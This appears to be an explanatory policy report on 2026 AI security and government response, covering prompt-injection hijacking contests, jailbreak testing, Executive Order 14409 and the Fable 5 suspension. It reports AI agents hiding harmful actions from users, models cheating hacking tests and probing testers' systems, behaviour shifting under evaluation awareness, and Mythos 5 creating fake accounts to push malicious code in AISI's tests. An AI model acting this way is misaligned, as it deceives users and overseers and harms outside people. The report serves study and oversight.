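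*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a second contest, which concentrated on hijacking and set a stricter standard for success. In most of the 41 scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and hid it from the user. In one, an assistant that should have looked for urgent emails marked a message about a critical deadline as read and left it out of its summary, so a user who read only the summary would have had no reason to suspect anything.

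The 464 participants attempted about 272,000 attacks on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, including at least once against each model. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (the lower percentages in the table above). Successes rose roughly in line with attempts, and the participants showed no sign of running out of ideas.

The Opus result also shows that a single average can mislead. Participants made about 12,000 attempts against the model across 37 scenarios, or about 324 per scenario if spread evenly. If each attempt had the same 0.5% chance of working, the formula would predict success in about 30 scenarios, but participants succeeded in 13. Uneven effort may explain some of the difference, but the model was probably much weaker in a few situations than in others, and a company choosing an agent would need to know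 which situations those were.

Attacks that defeated the most resistant model, Opus 4.5, were especially likely to work on others. Dziemian and colleagues took the 44 selected attacks that had defeated Opus and tried them on the other models, where between 44% and 81% succeeded, depending on the model. Attacks that had defeated the weaker Qwen3 VL, from the Chinese company Alibaba, never worked on Opus. Because the best attacks work on so many models, there is good reason to keep them private. Each developer received the attacks on its own models and on open ones, while AISI and CAISI received all of them. The two governments can therefore look for weaknesses that competing companies' models share, which no single company can do with its own portion.

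These rates do not predict real crime, because participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, whereas an ordinary attacker would have to guess. Participants were also limited to one turn, and most of the models ran without the extended reasoning that users can often switch on. Dziemian and colleagues treat the results as an upper bound for attacks of this kind. They recommend limiting what the agent can do and keeping untrusted text from directing it, because training the model to resist has not been enough. Their advice resembles the British Code's rule on permissions.

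CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* explains that contests help because attackers keep changing their methods, while a published test stays the same. Gray Swan has repeated the contest with new scenarios. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds between late 2025 and August 2026, with AISI and CAISI as partners.

### Chinese and American models compared

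President Trump's AI Action Plan of 2025 directed CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models. CAISI's first large report, in September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow an attacker's instructions as agents using American frontier models. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails, ran malicious software and gave away passwords. With a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

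Lutnick presented the results as proof that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The developer Eric Hartford objected in an essay, *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, that the evaluation contained no evidence of malicious code, hidden backdoors or data theft in the models. This is a fair objection to anyone who read the evaluation as proof of sabotage, but it doesn't refute the main security result, that strangers can easily hijack the models. That makes them a poor choice for reading a company's email, whatever their developer intended.

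Another weakness of the comparison is that all four American models came from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models were also among the most resistant in the later hijacking contest. The most vulnerable model in that contest was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which participants defeated more often than Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot. CAISI had good evidence that DeepSeek's models were less secure than certain American competitors, but much less evidence that Chinese models are generally less secure than American ones.

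CAISI's evaluations also measure political content, which has little to do with attacks. When CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, the answers matched about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points in Chinese but 7% in English. Buyers may want to know this, but a reader who sees one verdict on "shortcomings and risks" has to separate the censorship findings from the security findings.

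CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published in May 2026, measured general ability more carefully. DeepSeek's own results put the model level with American models released about two months earlier, but CAISI estimated that it was about eight months behind. CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results. Two of them were not public, so DeepSeek was unlikely to have trained the model on their questions, but outsiders cannot easily check those scores.

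To combine the results, CAISI used a method from educational testing that treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. It gives each model an ability score and each task a difficulty score, then uses the difference to estimate the model's chance of success, which is 50% when the two are equal. On CAISI's published scale, 200 extra points roughly triple the odds of solving a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving the same task were more than ten times DeepSeek's.

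The single score hid large differences between subjects. DeepSeek V4 Pro nearly matched the best American models on mathematics, but solved only an estimated 32% of a set of difficult hacking challenges, against 71% for GPT-5.5. CAISI also reported that the Chinese model was cheaper to run than a comparable American one on five of seven benchmarks, whereas in 2025 it had emphasised an American cost advantage. Because CAISI was willing to report this unwelcome result, its later evaluation is more persuasive than the Secretary's commentary on the earlier one.

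### Stronger safeguards and a narrower gap

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* contains the best public evidence that safeguards can improve. The time AISI's red teamers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models, roughly a 40-fold increase, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Protection still varied between companies.

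Forty times a few minutes is only a few hours, which an experienced attacker could spend in a day. Many casual attackers would give up, though, and the developer would have more time to notice. The measure depends on the skill of AISI's staff, who may be faster than most criminals but slower than a well-funded intelligence agency. It is best for comparing models attacked by similar testers.

These gains mostly apply to closed models, which run on computers that the developer controls. Anybody can download an open-weight model, run it privately and train it to stop refusing requests. The developer cannot suspend a suspicious account or repair copies that are already on other people's computers, so the cycle of attack and repair stops working after release.

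In July 2026 AISI reported that two recent open models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, performed about as well at hacking as frontier closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. CAISI similarly found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, had hacking abilities close to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released that February. CAISI's eight-month estimate for DeepSeek covered four other subjects as well as hacking, so it is compatible with AISI's range.

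A gap of that size gives defenders a rough timetable. If a closed model makes a new kind of attack practical in January, an open model with similar ability may be available by summer, and the closed model's safeguards will not apply to people using the open one. AISI's range covers two models and may not hold for the next one, but a software company can reasonably use the interval to find and fix flaws in its own products.

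Developers can try to build protection into an open model by removing dangerous material from its training data. AISI tested this on open models that work with proteins, and reported in October 2026 that the filtering removed the targeted abilities without much damage to others. But the protection did not necessarily survive further training, which anyone with the weights can attempt.

### What a failed attack can prove

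Testers can prove that a jailbreak exists by finding one, but failing to find one is much weaker evidence that none exists. If the true success rate were 1%, 300 independent attempts would all fail about 5% of the time, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.049. So 300 failures do not quite rule out a rate at which a patient attacker would usually succeed within a few hundred attempts. The calculation also depends on the testers' attacks resembling those a real attacker would invent, and the jump from 11% to 81% shows how wrong that assumption can be.

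Time limits make the problem worse, because a pre-release test has to fit around a launch date, while an attacker can begin when the product appears and continue for months. Both OpenAI and Anthropic reported that long collaborations uncovered more than a single test could. In mid-2026 AISI also found that agents could solve harder tasks when it raised the usual limit on how much computing they could use. A test with a low limit may therefore underestimate what a well-funded attacker could get from the same model.

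The scores can mislead even when testers have enough time. Testers who check only whether a model reached the answer could mistake cheating for the skill they wanted to measure. The AI Security Institute (AISI) found cheating in all its tests of hacking ability in July 2026. In one test, a set-up mistake had made the task impossible, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to reach the testing system itself. The attempt triggered a security alert but did no damage. AISI treated its counts of cheating as minimums because the monitor could miss cases.

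Models also increasingly suspect that they are being tested. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview, the model whose hacking ability had alarmed ministers, privately considered this possibility in about 29% of transcripts, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. For the newer Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's investigators judged that awareness of a test had influenced a real choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models.

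These percentages measure different things, since a model can recognise a possible test without changing its behaviour. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) complained that Anthropic had estimated neither the size nor the direction of the effect of such awareness on how Mythos 5.2 behaved. Without that estimate, an official cannot tell how far to discount a good result.

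After agents in one of AISI's tests acted against real people, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) advised testers to treat harmful actions as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. The model often gave invalid reasons for believing that its targets were simulated, so that belief did little to excuse its actions.

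The Institute for Security and Technology would rely less on tests before release and more on gradual releases, live monitoring and repeated decisions about whether a model may stay in use. Monitoring often means that a second AI model reads an agent's actions and written reasoning and tries to stop the agent before it does harm, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Monitoring has become harder too. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2 December 2026) reported from AISI's pre-deployment tests that many of the properties such monitors depend on were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

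## How did AI's hacking ability change policy in 2026?

Before 2026, developers usually responded to a worrying test result by fixing the product. In April 2026, Anthropic announced a model so good at breaking into computers that officials began to ask who should have access to it. Within four months, President Trump had signed an executive order on such models, the Commerce Department had forced two of them out of use for part of June, and the White House had written a procedure, still unpublished, for examining new ones.

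### What the testers measured

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April but decided against a public release because the model could find and exploit software flaws so quickly. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Anthropic gave the model to more than 40 organisations so they could look for weaknesses in their own systems. It called this Project Glasswing.

UK AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview on "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could complete the expert-level exercises before April 2025. Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time, according to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

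A real intrusion combines many of the skills that those exercises test separately, so AISI had built The Last Ones, a simulated company network that takes an attacker 32 steps to complete, from initial reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimated that a person would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

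Mythos Preview failed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial equipment. It got stuck among the ordinary office computers, so AISI learned little about its skill with industrial machinery. In May, a newer version finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). No model had passed Cooling Tower before, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

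With only ten attempts, three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so the rise from three to six could be luck. The success on Cooling Tower, which no earlier model had completed, is better evidence of progress.

The simulations were also easier than most real targets because they had no defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once it was given access to the network. However, the model's performance was still improving when it reached AISI's limit on computing.

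CAISI was reportedly also testing Mythos in April, but it does not appear to have published any scores for the model. The hacking results it published that spring were for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Most public evidence on Mythos therefore comes from Anthropic and AISI.

Sceptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating. Some pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). This is a good reason to doubt that Mythos was unique, but it gives governments little reason to relax, because it means that more than one company could build such a model.

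### The first responses

In Britain, ministers wrote to business leaders on 15 April, citing AISI's analysis. AISI itself advised basic precautions: installing security updates, controlling who can log in to what, and keeping records that would reveal an intruder. It also recommended Cyber Essentials, the NCSC's scheme for protecting organisations against common attacks. The British response therefore focused on protecting likely victims and left decisions about the model to Anthropic.

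American officials were at first preoccupied with getting access to Mythos. The NSA was using it, although the Defense Department, which oversees the NSA, had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" during a dispute over military uses of the company's models. CISA, which helps banks and power companies prepare for attacks, had received a briefing but not the model, so it could not test the tool those companies were worried about. Axios reported that Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, was among those negotiating wider access for civilian agencies.

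Outside specialists wanted policymakers to do more. In *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, IAPS, an AI policy think tank, urged them to treat Mythos and the trend behind it as a national security risk that needed urgent action. It noted that models had already shown sophisticated hacking skills throughout 2025.

The White House drafted an executive order, but Trump at first declined to sign it because he thought it was too regulatory. The leaked draft gave the government 90 days to review a new model. The order he signed on 2 June shortened this to 30 days and was otherwise almost the same, according to a comparison in *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, a post on LessWrong.

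### Executive Order 14409, clause by clause

Section 2 of the order, as printed in the Federal Register, concerns defence. Clauses (a) and (b) require the bodies responsible for national security and military systems to prioritise protecting them. Clause (c) directs CISA to issue binding directives to civilian agencies and to help others, such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, obtain security tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". Clauses (e) and (f) cover grants for AI that detects flaws and the hiring of cybersecurity specialists.

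Clause (d) created the clearinghouse for software flaws, in which participation is voluntary. If AI models at two banks find the same flaw in a widely used payments program and the banks don't coordinate, both report it, and the program's few maintainers check it twice while a worse flaw waits. The clearinghouse is supposed to remove such duplicates, decide which flaws are most urgent, and help distribute the repairs.

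The Treasury had 30 days to set it up with the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director. In July, the White House (2026) announced the result, Gold Eagle, and said it had already begun to receive and rank reports, but gave no figures for flaws received or repaired. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, describes competing state and private schemes that emerged at about the same time. A company with a flaw to report must now choose among these schemes and Gold Eagle, which could bring back some of the duplication Gold Eagle was meant to remove.

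The NSA knows more than most agencies about how attackers use flaws, partly because it breaks into foreign systems itself. That work also gives it a reason to keep some flaws secret for its own use, and the order does not specify whether it may do so.

Section 3(a) requires a classified benchmarking process, in effect secret tests of hacking ability, and a threshold above which a model counts as a covered frontier model. The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser, the director of CISA and others in the Defense Department. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would not be covered.

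The order moved the most important judgement about hacking ability from CAISI, a civilian testing centre, to the NSA, an intelligence agency. Officials had to consult NIST about the section as a whole, but the NSA's director did not have to consult it about the threshold, and the order never mentions CAISI. That same month, officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while they carried out the order, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The pause was either short or incomplete, since CAISI and its British partner published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) in July.

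Clause (b) calls for a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask the government whether a model in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government can also choose those partners together.

The 30 days come before a limited release, although short summaries often present them as a countdown to public release. If a company planned to give a covered model to selected banks on 1 October, the government could have it from 1 September. The order sets no interval between the limited release and a public one. Trusted partners are meant to use the time between the two releases to find and fix their own weaknesses before attackers get a similar tool. Project Glasswing worked on the same principle, except that Anthropic chose the partners.

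Under clause (c), nothing in Section 3 authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Officials keep the powers they hold under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

Section 4 tells the Attorney General to give priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. It creates no new offence.

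### National Security Presidential Memorandum 11

On 5 June Trump issued a related memorandum, NSPM-11, on the government's own use of AI for national security. The Congressional Research Service, Congress's research arm, summarises it in the briefing *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The memorandum directs defence and intelligence agencies to make the most advanced frontier models "broadly available to national security professionals" and to ensure that the systems they adopt are reliable and controllable. It also directs the Defense and Energy Departments, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA to help industry secure its data centres and AI technology. This help could include joint testing and research.

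Under the two documents, the NSA sets the threshold for covered models, helps companies protect them and is an eager user of them. An agency that wants a model for its own work has a reason to examine it early and closely, but it may also have a reason to stay on good terms with the company that makes it.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to Glasswing partners. On the afternoon of 12 June, the company received a US government directive barring all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from both models. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both models off for everybody, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, according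 to its later post *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers had got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic reported that weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. If that is right, the suspension took very little away from attackers. But Anthropic ran those tests itself and had a stake in the result, and the government has not published its own evidence.

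A senior official gave a different reason in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. The official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to problems with the release, so the dispute may have been as much about the company's response as about how serious the flaw was.

Anthropic said that the American government, AISI and private testers had spent thousands of hours red teaming the safeguards before the launch, and that none of them had found a universal jailbreak. The Amazon technique is consistent with that result because it unlocked only a particular kind of request.

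Over the next two weeks Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged more harmless programming requests. About 100 organisations regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, the government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The NSA had been among the users affected, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026).

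Anthropic also reported that CAISI had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic relayed this fairly, CAISI's view of the old safeguards counts against the case for the suspension. It is unclear whether anybody consulted CAISI before the directive went out.

Part of the trouble was that nobody had agreed how bad a jailbreak must be before a government should step in. Anthropic has since begun drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak on four things:

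- how far it takes the attacker beyond existing tools;
- how many kinds of attack it helps with;
- how easily someone could turn it into a real attack;
- how easily someone could discover it.

If Anthropic is right that other models could do the same work, the Amazon technique would score low on the scale's first criterion. The scale would let officials debate a technique's score instead of whether to call it a "jailbreak", but the companies drafting the scale would also have their own products rated on it.

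The legal basis was also uncertain. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* pointed out that the government never published the directive. American export rules can treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog argued that these rules fit a chatbot awkwardly, because the Commerce Department's export bureau had held that potential access does not count as a release, and a model's future answers do not exist yet. The department could in principle have put the models themselves on its control list, but in May 2025 it had rescinded the rule that would have created the relevant category.

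### Is the voluntary scheme voluntary?

OpenAI had planned an open launch for GPT-5.6. On 26 June, at the government's request, it released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. The administration approved a broad launch around 8 July. OpenAI said it did not want such reviews to become the long-term default.

Critics with quite different politics argued that the government had in effect created a licensing system. An essay in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the order had set up involuntary pre-approval, and cited Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 as confirmation. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reached the same conclusion from the left. It accepted that the action against Anthropic might have been legitimate, but warned that a president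 could use such unwritten power to favour allies, for example by giving one political party early access to a model before an election.

The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* describes a partnership with industry and repeats that the order creates no licensing requirement, which is legally correct. Just Security argued that the President could not have imposed mandatory licensing anyway unless an existing or new statute authorized it, and that courts would quickly have blocked an attempt.

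The disagreement is about what happens to a company that refuses, and there is no clear example of that. Anthropic had worked with the administration for ten weeks and had not refused a review, and the suspension followed a report about a product already on sale. OpenAI agreed to the government's request two weeks after Anthropic lost access to its own customers. A company in that position doesn't need to be threatened, so the critics' description of GPT-5.6 is persuasive even though the order contains no threat.

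### The unpublished framework

The order's deadline for the voluntary framework was 1 August, and a White House official said the administration had met it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. They had not yet seen the details of the finished version on the morning of 4 August, when the White House was about to brief companies, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*.

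Going by the order, the framework should explain how a developer finds out whether a model is covered, how the government will protect the model against theft, leaks and disloyal staff during the 30 days, and how trusted partners are chosen. Semafor's sources expected it to resemble the evaluations already under way. Open-source models came up at the briefing, which Nvidia staff attended, but Axios could not establish what anyone said about them (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026).

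CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found no public version of the framework on 10 September. Adam Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, found none a month later, and there was still no sign of publication by early December. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) lists what remains unclear, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Any limit on sharing would matter to AISI, which needs the companies' permission to test models before release.

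It is also hard to tell whether anyone has used the framework. Hale (2026) reported in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* that in June OpenAI, Google and others were submitting models for White House review, and officials were pressing Meta to join. Those reviews and the limited release of GPT-5.6 came before the framework existed. No developer appears to have announced a submission under the finished version. If reviews under the framework resemble the earlier ones, outsiders might not notice the difference.

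Smaller developers are at a disadvantage. Only a select group of companies know the contents of the White House's framework for evaluating AI models, according to *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). A start-up outside that group has to decide whether to volunteer for an evaluation without being able to read the procedure. Critics warned that Washington might be deciding which companies get a head start, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026).

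### Gaps in coverage

The Congressional Research Service identified three ways a voluntary review could miss dangerous models. Major developers might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the risks.

Moonshot and Z.ai have little reason to show their models to the NSA before release, and the best open models are only months behind the closed ones at hacking. The criteria cover only hacking. OpenAI's and Anthropic's work with government testers took much longer than 30 days.

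The Congressional Research Service also raised practical problems. A government store of model details and unrepaired software flaws would be an attractive target for spies. The order relies on existing budgets, and the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse for the 2027 financial year. The order also does not settle which organisation should do the technical work of building the benchmark.

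### Who should check the NSA?

Mingyan Liu's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) objects to concentrating authority in the NSA. As Liu sees it, the agency's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and no qualified outsider can catch a mistake.

Liu's reading is the natural one, because the order names nobody else to judge a model, but the wording leaves a little room for doubt. The sentence that gives the director the decision comes directly after the instruction to set a threshold, and the clause on individual models refers only to "the Federal Government". A test that is too easy would cover harmless models and waste the reviewers' time, while one that measures the wrong skills would let a dangerous model through.

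Liu proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centres as assessors. These non-profit organisations, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, do technical work for the government under long-term contracts. They already have secure buildings and suitable staff, and their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers they would assess. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. Liu compares this arrangement with FedRAMP, the government's programme for approving cloud services.

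The proposal would let a second group of experts find technical errors, though it would take some extra time and money. It would do less for independence, because the centres, which need no money from Anthropic or OpenAI, rely on funding from the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. An assessor might hesitate to tell a major client that its benchmark is badly designed. That problem would be smaller if the centres also reported to NIST or Congress.

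Liu also wants NIST, in consultation with the NSA and CISA, to publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does. A water company could then see whether it qualified and challenge a refusal. Under the current order, nobody outside the process can tell whether the government chose a partner for its importance to the country or for its connections.

### The case for secrecy

There are good reasons to classify the benchmark. Developers could train their models on published test questions. A company that knew the exact threshold could also stop just short of it. And realistic tests of hacking ability might reveal which flaws the NSA knows about, or which kinds of attack it fears most.

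These reasons apply to the questions, the answers and perhaps the threshold, but not to rules on confidentiality, the steps for submitting a model or the qualifications of a trusted partner. The order itself makes this distinction by classifying the benchmarking process but not the framework. When Axios asked about this, a White House official replied that just because something is unclassified "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". That is true, but it doesn't explain why the framework should be withheld.

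Secrecy may also keep a test from the engineers who could best judge whether it makes sense because, as the LessWrong post pointed out, most employees of AI laboratories have no security clearance. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objected that outsiders will not learn the reasoning behind any result. But the order lets officials share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", which could partly address the complaint if they share generously.

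## What have experts told governments about losing control of AI?

Executive Order 14409 is aimed at models that people could use to break into computers. During 2026 governments also had to respond to AI agents that targeted systems nobody had told them to attack. Some experts had warned about loss of control since before Britain founded its institute, but until agents could hack well, they based their warnings mostly on argument.

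### From a distant worry to a security problem

In 2023, critics such as Neil Lawrence thought the British taskforce was too concerned with hypothetical future systems. The objection had some force then, because a chatbot that only answers questions can do little unless a person carries out its suggestions. An AI agent can run programs and work for hours without supervision. If it is also good at hacking, its operators must limit its access, watch what it does and be ready to shut it out, much like a company with a disloyal employee. Security agencies have advised organisations on those tasks for years.

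AISI's research followed this change. In March 2026 it released a test of whether agents can break out of a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. In April it placed OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox on its own research platform. AISI reported that the agent got far enough past the initial countermeasures to identify the institute by name, infer who a human operator was and reconstruct a timeline of some of the institute's research. This is far short of escaping, but an agent that can work out where it is may also be able to tell that it is being tested.

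OpenAI's agents breached the systems of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the Australian prime minister complained that the company had taken far too long to reveal it. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, warned in October that a similar attack on Britain was "likely, if not inevitable" (Woollacott, *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, 2026). A month later, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reported in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that agents had recently broken out of test environments, accessed government systems and bypassed safeguards. The committee argued that these incidents had damaged the public trust on which wider use of AI depends.

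Such incidents differ from attacks in which a person uses AI as a tool. In late November an attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) forced some of its services offline, and the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, cited evidence that AI had assisted it. If a criminal directed the attack, it is a reason for better defences but not evidence about whether developers can control their systems. Both dangers stem from models having become much better at hacking.

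### The incident at AISI

The best-documented case happened at AISI, the British government's testing body. In late July 2026, AISI was testing how well several models could hack. Each agent had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that AISI had given the agents internet access, which was then its standard practice in such tests, and had switched off the safeguards that normally stop a public model from helping with hacking. The internet access was meant to give the agents the same tools as a real attacker.

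Between 25 and 28 July, some of the agents used that access against people and organisations outside the test. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people will install. It submitted malicious code to an open-source project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer into accepting it. The attempt failed, and AISI (2026) reported that no real-world harm resulted.

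AISI's security team noticed on 28 July that data was leaving a test system through an anonymity network, according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). Staff then reviewed 122 attempts at two hacking challenges. They found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, according to passages of AISI's incident report quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

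The actions were concentrated in ten runs. Anthropic counted nine of these among 43 runs of Mythos 5. If those 43 runs are all part of AISI's 122, Mythos 5 took such actions in about 21% of its runs, while the other models did so in one of the remaining 79, or about 1%. The numbers are small and come from only two challenges, but a gap that wide is unlikely to be due to chance.

In August AISI did not know how far the agent had understood that its targets were real. AISI also accepted that its own design choices had "to some degree" enabled the behaviour. To learn more, Järviniemi and colleagues recreated the test in simulation, studied the reasoning of Mythos 5 and other models, and asked them what the task allowed.

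Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. This was not always an honest mistake, it seems, because the model also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it answered that doing so would harm real people. Still, it may not have considered that harm while it worked. The difference hardly matters to the people attacked, and for developers it means that teaching a model the rules is not enough. The researchers found similar, though less prominent, problems in models from other companies.

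In its own assessment, Anthropic called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty". Both investigations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested. They reached different conclusions about why newer models had behaved better, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). One explanation is better training, and the other is that the newer models were more aware of being tested, in which case the improvement might disappear outside a test.

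AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests after the incident. Before resuming them, it promised to tighten controls on internet access, monitor tests while they run, and review how it designs tests and the environments around them. The NCSC helped with this work. AISI explained in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that the first phase was complete by 1 October and it could resume most of its testing.

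The second of those changes shows that the institute, which advises others on how to monitor AI systems, had not been monitoring its own closely enough. The agents began acting outside their task on 25 July, and the security team did not notice for three days. Within a week of the discovery, the institute published an account that included its own share of the blame, which was more than OpenAI gave the Australian government.

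This fits the American agencies' definition of a "control incident", because neither the operator nor an attacker had told the agents to target outsiders. It was not a loss of control in the full sense, since nothing suggests that AISI was unable to stop the agents once it knew what they were doing.

### The October paper

On 22 September Burnham told the United Nations General Assembly that Britain would work towards principles and standards for developing the most capable AI systems securely and with appropriate transparency. Three weeks later AISI set out its part of that work in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026).

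The paper identifies two connected problems. The first is that models have improved so quickly that several of the practices developers use to manage risk and oversee their systems have fallen behind. The second is that risks are appearing earlier, while a company is still developing a model. Much of the testing of the previous three years relied on the assumption that danger begins with public release, so a test before release would come in time. The second problem weakens that assumption, because a developer may already have put an unreleased model to work as an agent on its own computers, where it can do damage before any outside tester has seen it.

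AISI therefore asked for new technical practices and controls that apply during development, and proposed to work them out with the companies and with bodies such as CAISSI. It said it was not trying to impose requirements. It hopes that agreed practice will later inform formal technical standards, much as the NCSC's 2023 guidelines led to the British Code and then to a European Standard. That process took about two years and drew mostly on settled security practice. There is less settled practice for controlling agents, and AISI had only just rebuilt its own.

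AISI's other work suggests why it thought the matter urgent. In May it examined how oversight of AI systems might deteriorate, and in July it described its attempts to defeat the monitors that developers use internally. In September it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models.

### The letter to the Prime Minister

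AISI's directors, De Zoete and Burnikell, put the concern much more strongly in a four-page letter to Burnham dated 29 November. The letter is the plainest public advice on loss of control that either government has received from its own testers. Its argument has several parts, some better supported by evidence than others.

The experts began by saying that nobody knows how to ensure that a model consistently does what its developers intend, and that there is no reliable evidence that current techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. The Mythos 5 investigation supports the first claim, since the model acted against limits that its makers and testers both wanted it to respect. The second claim does not predict that the techniques will fail.

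The directors wrote that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their successors without human involvement, had "come a lot closer in recent months" (*Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, The Straits Times, 2026). Their evidence came from AI companies. OpenAI valued its research agents' work in September at about twice what it paid its researchers, excluding shares. Anthropic reported that AI led 26% of its research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) includes these figures and notes that nobody has independently audited them.

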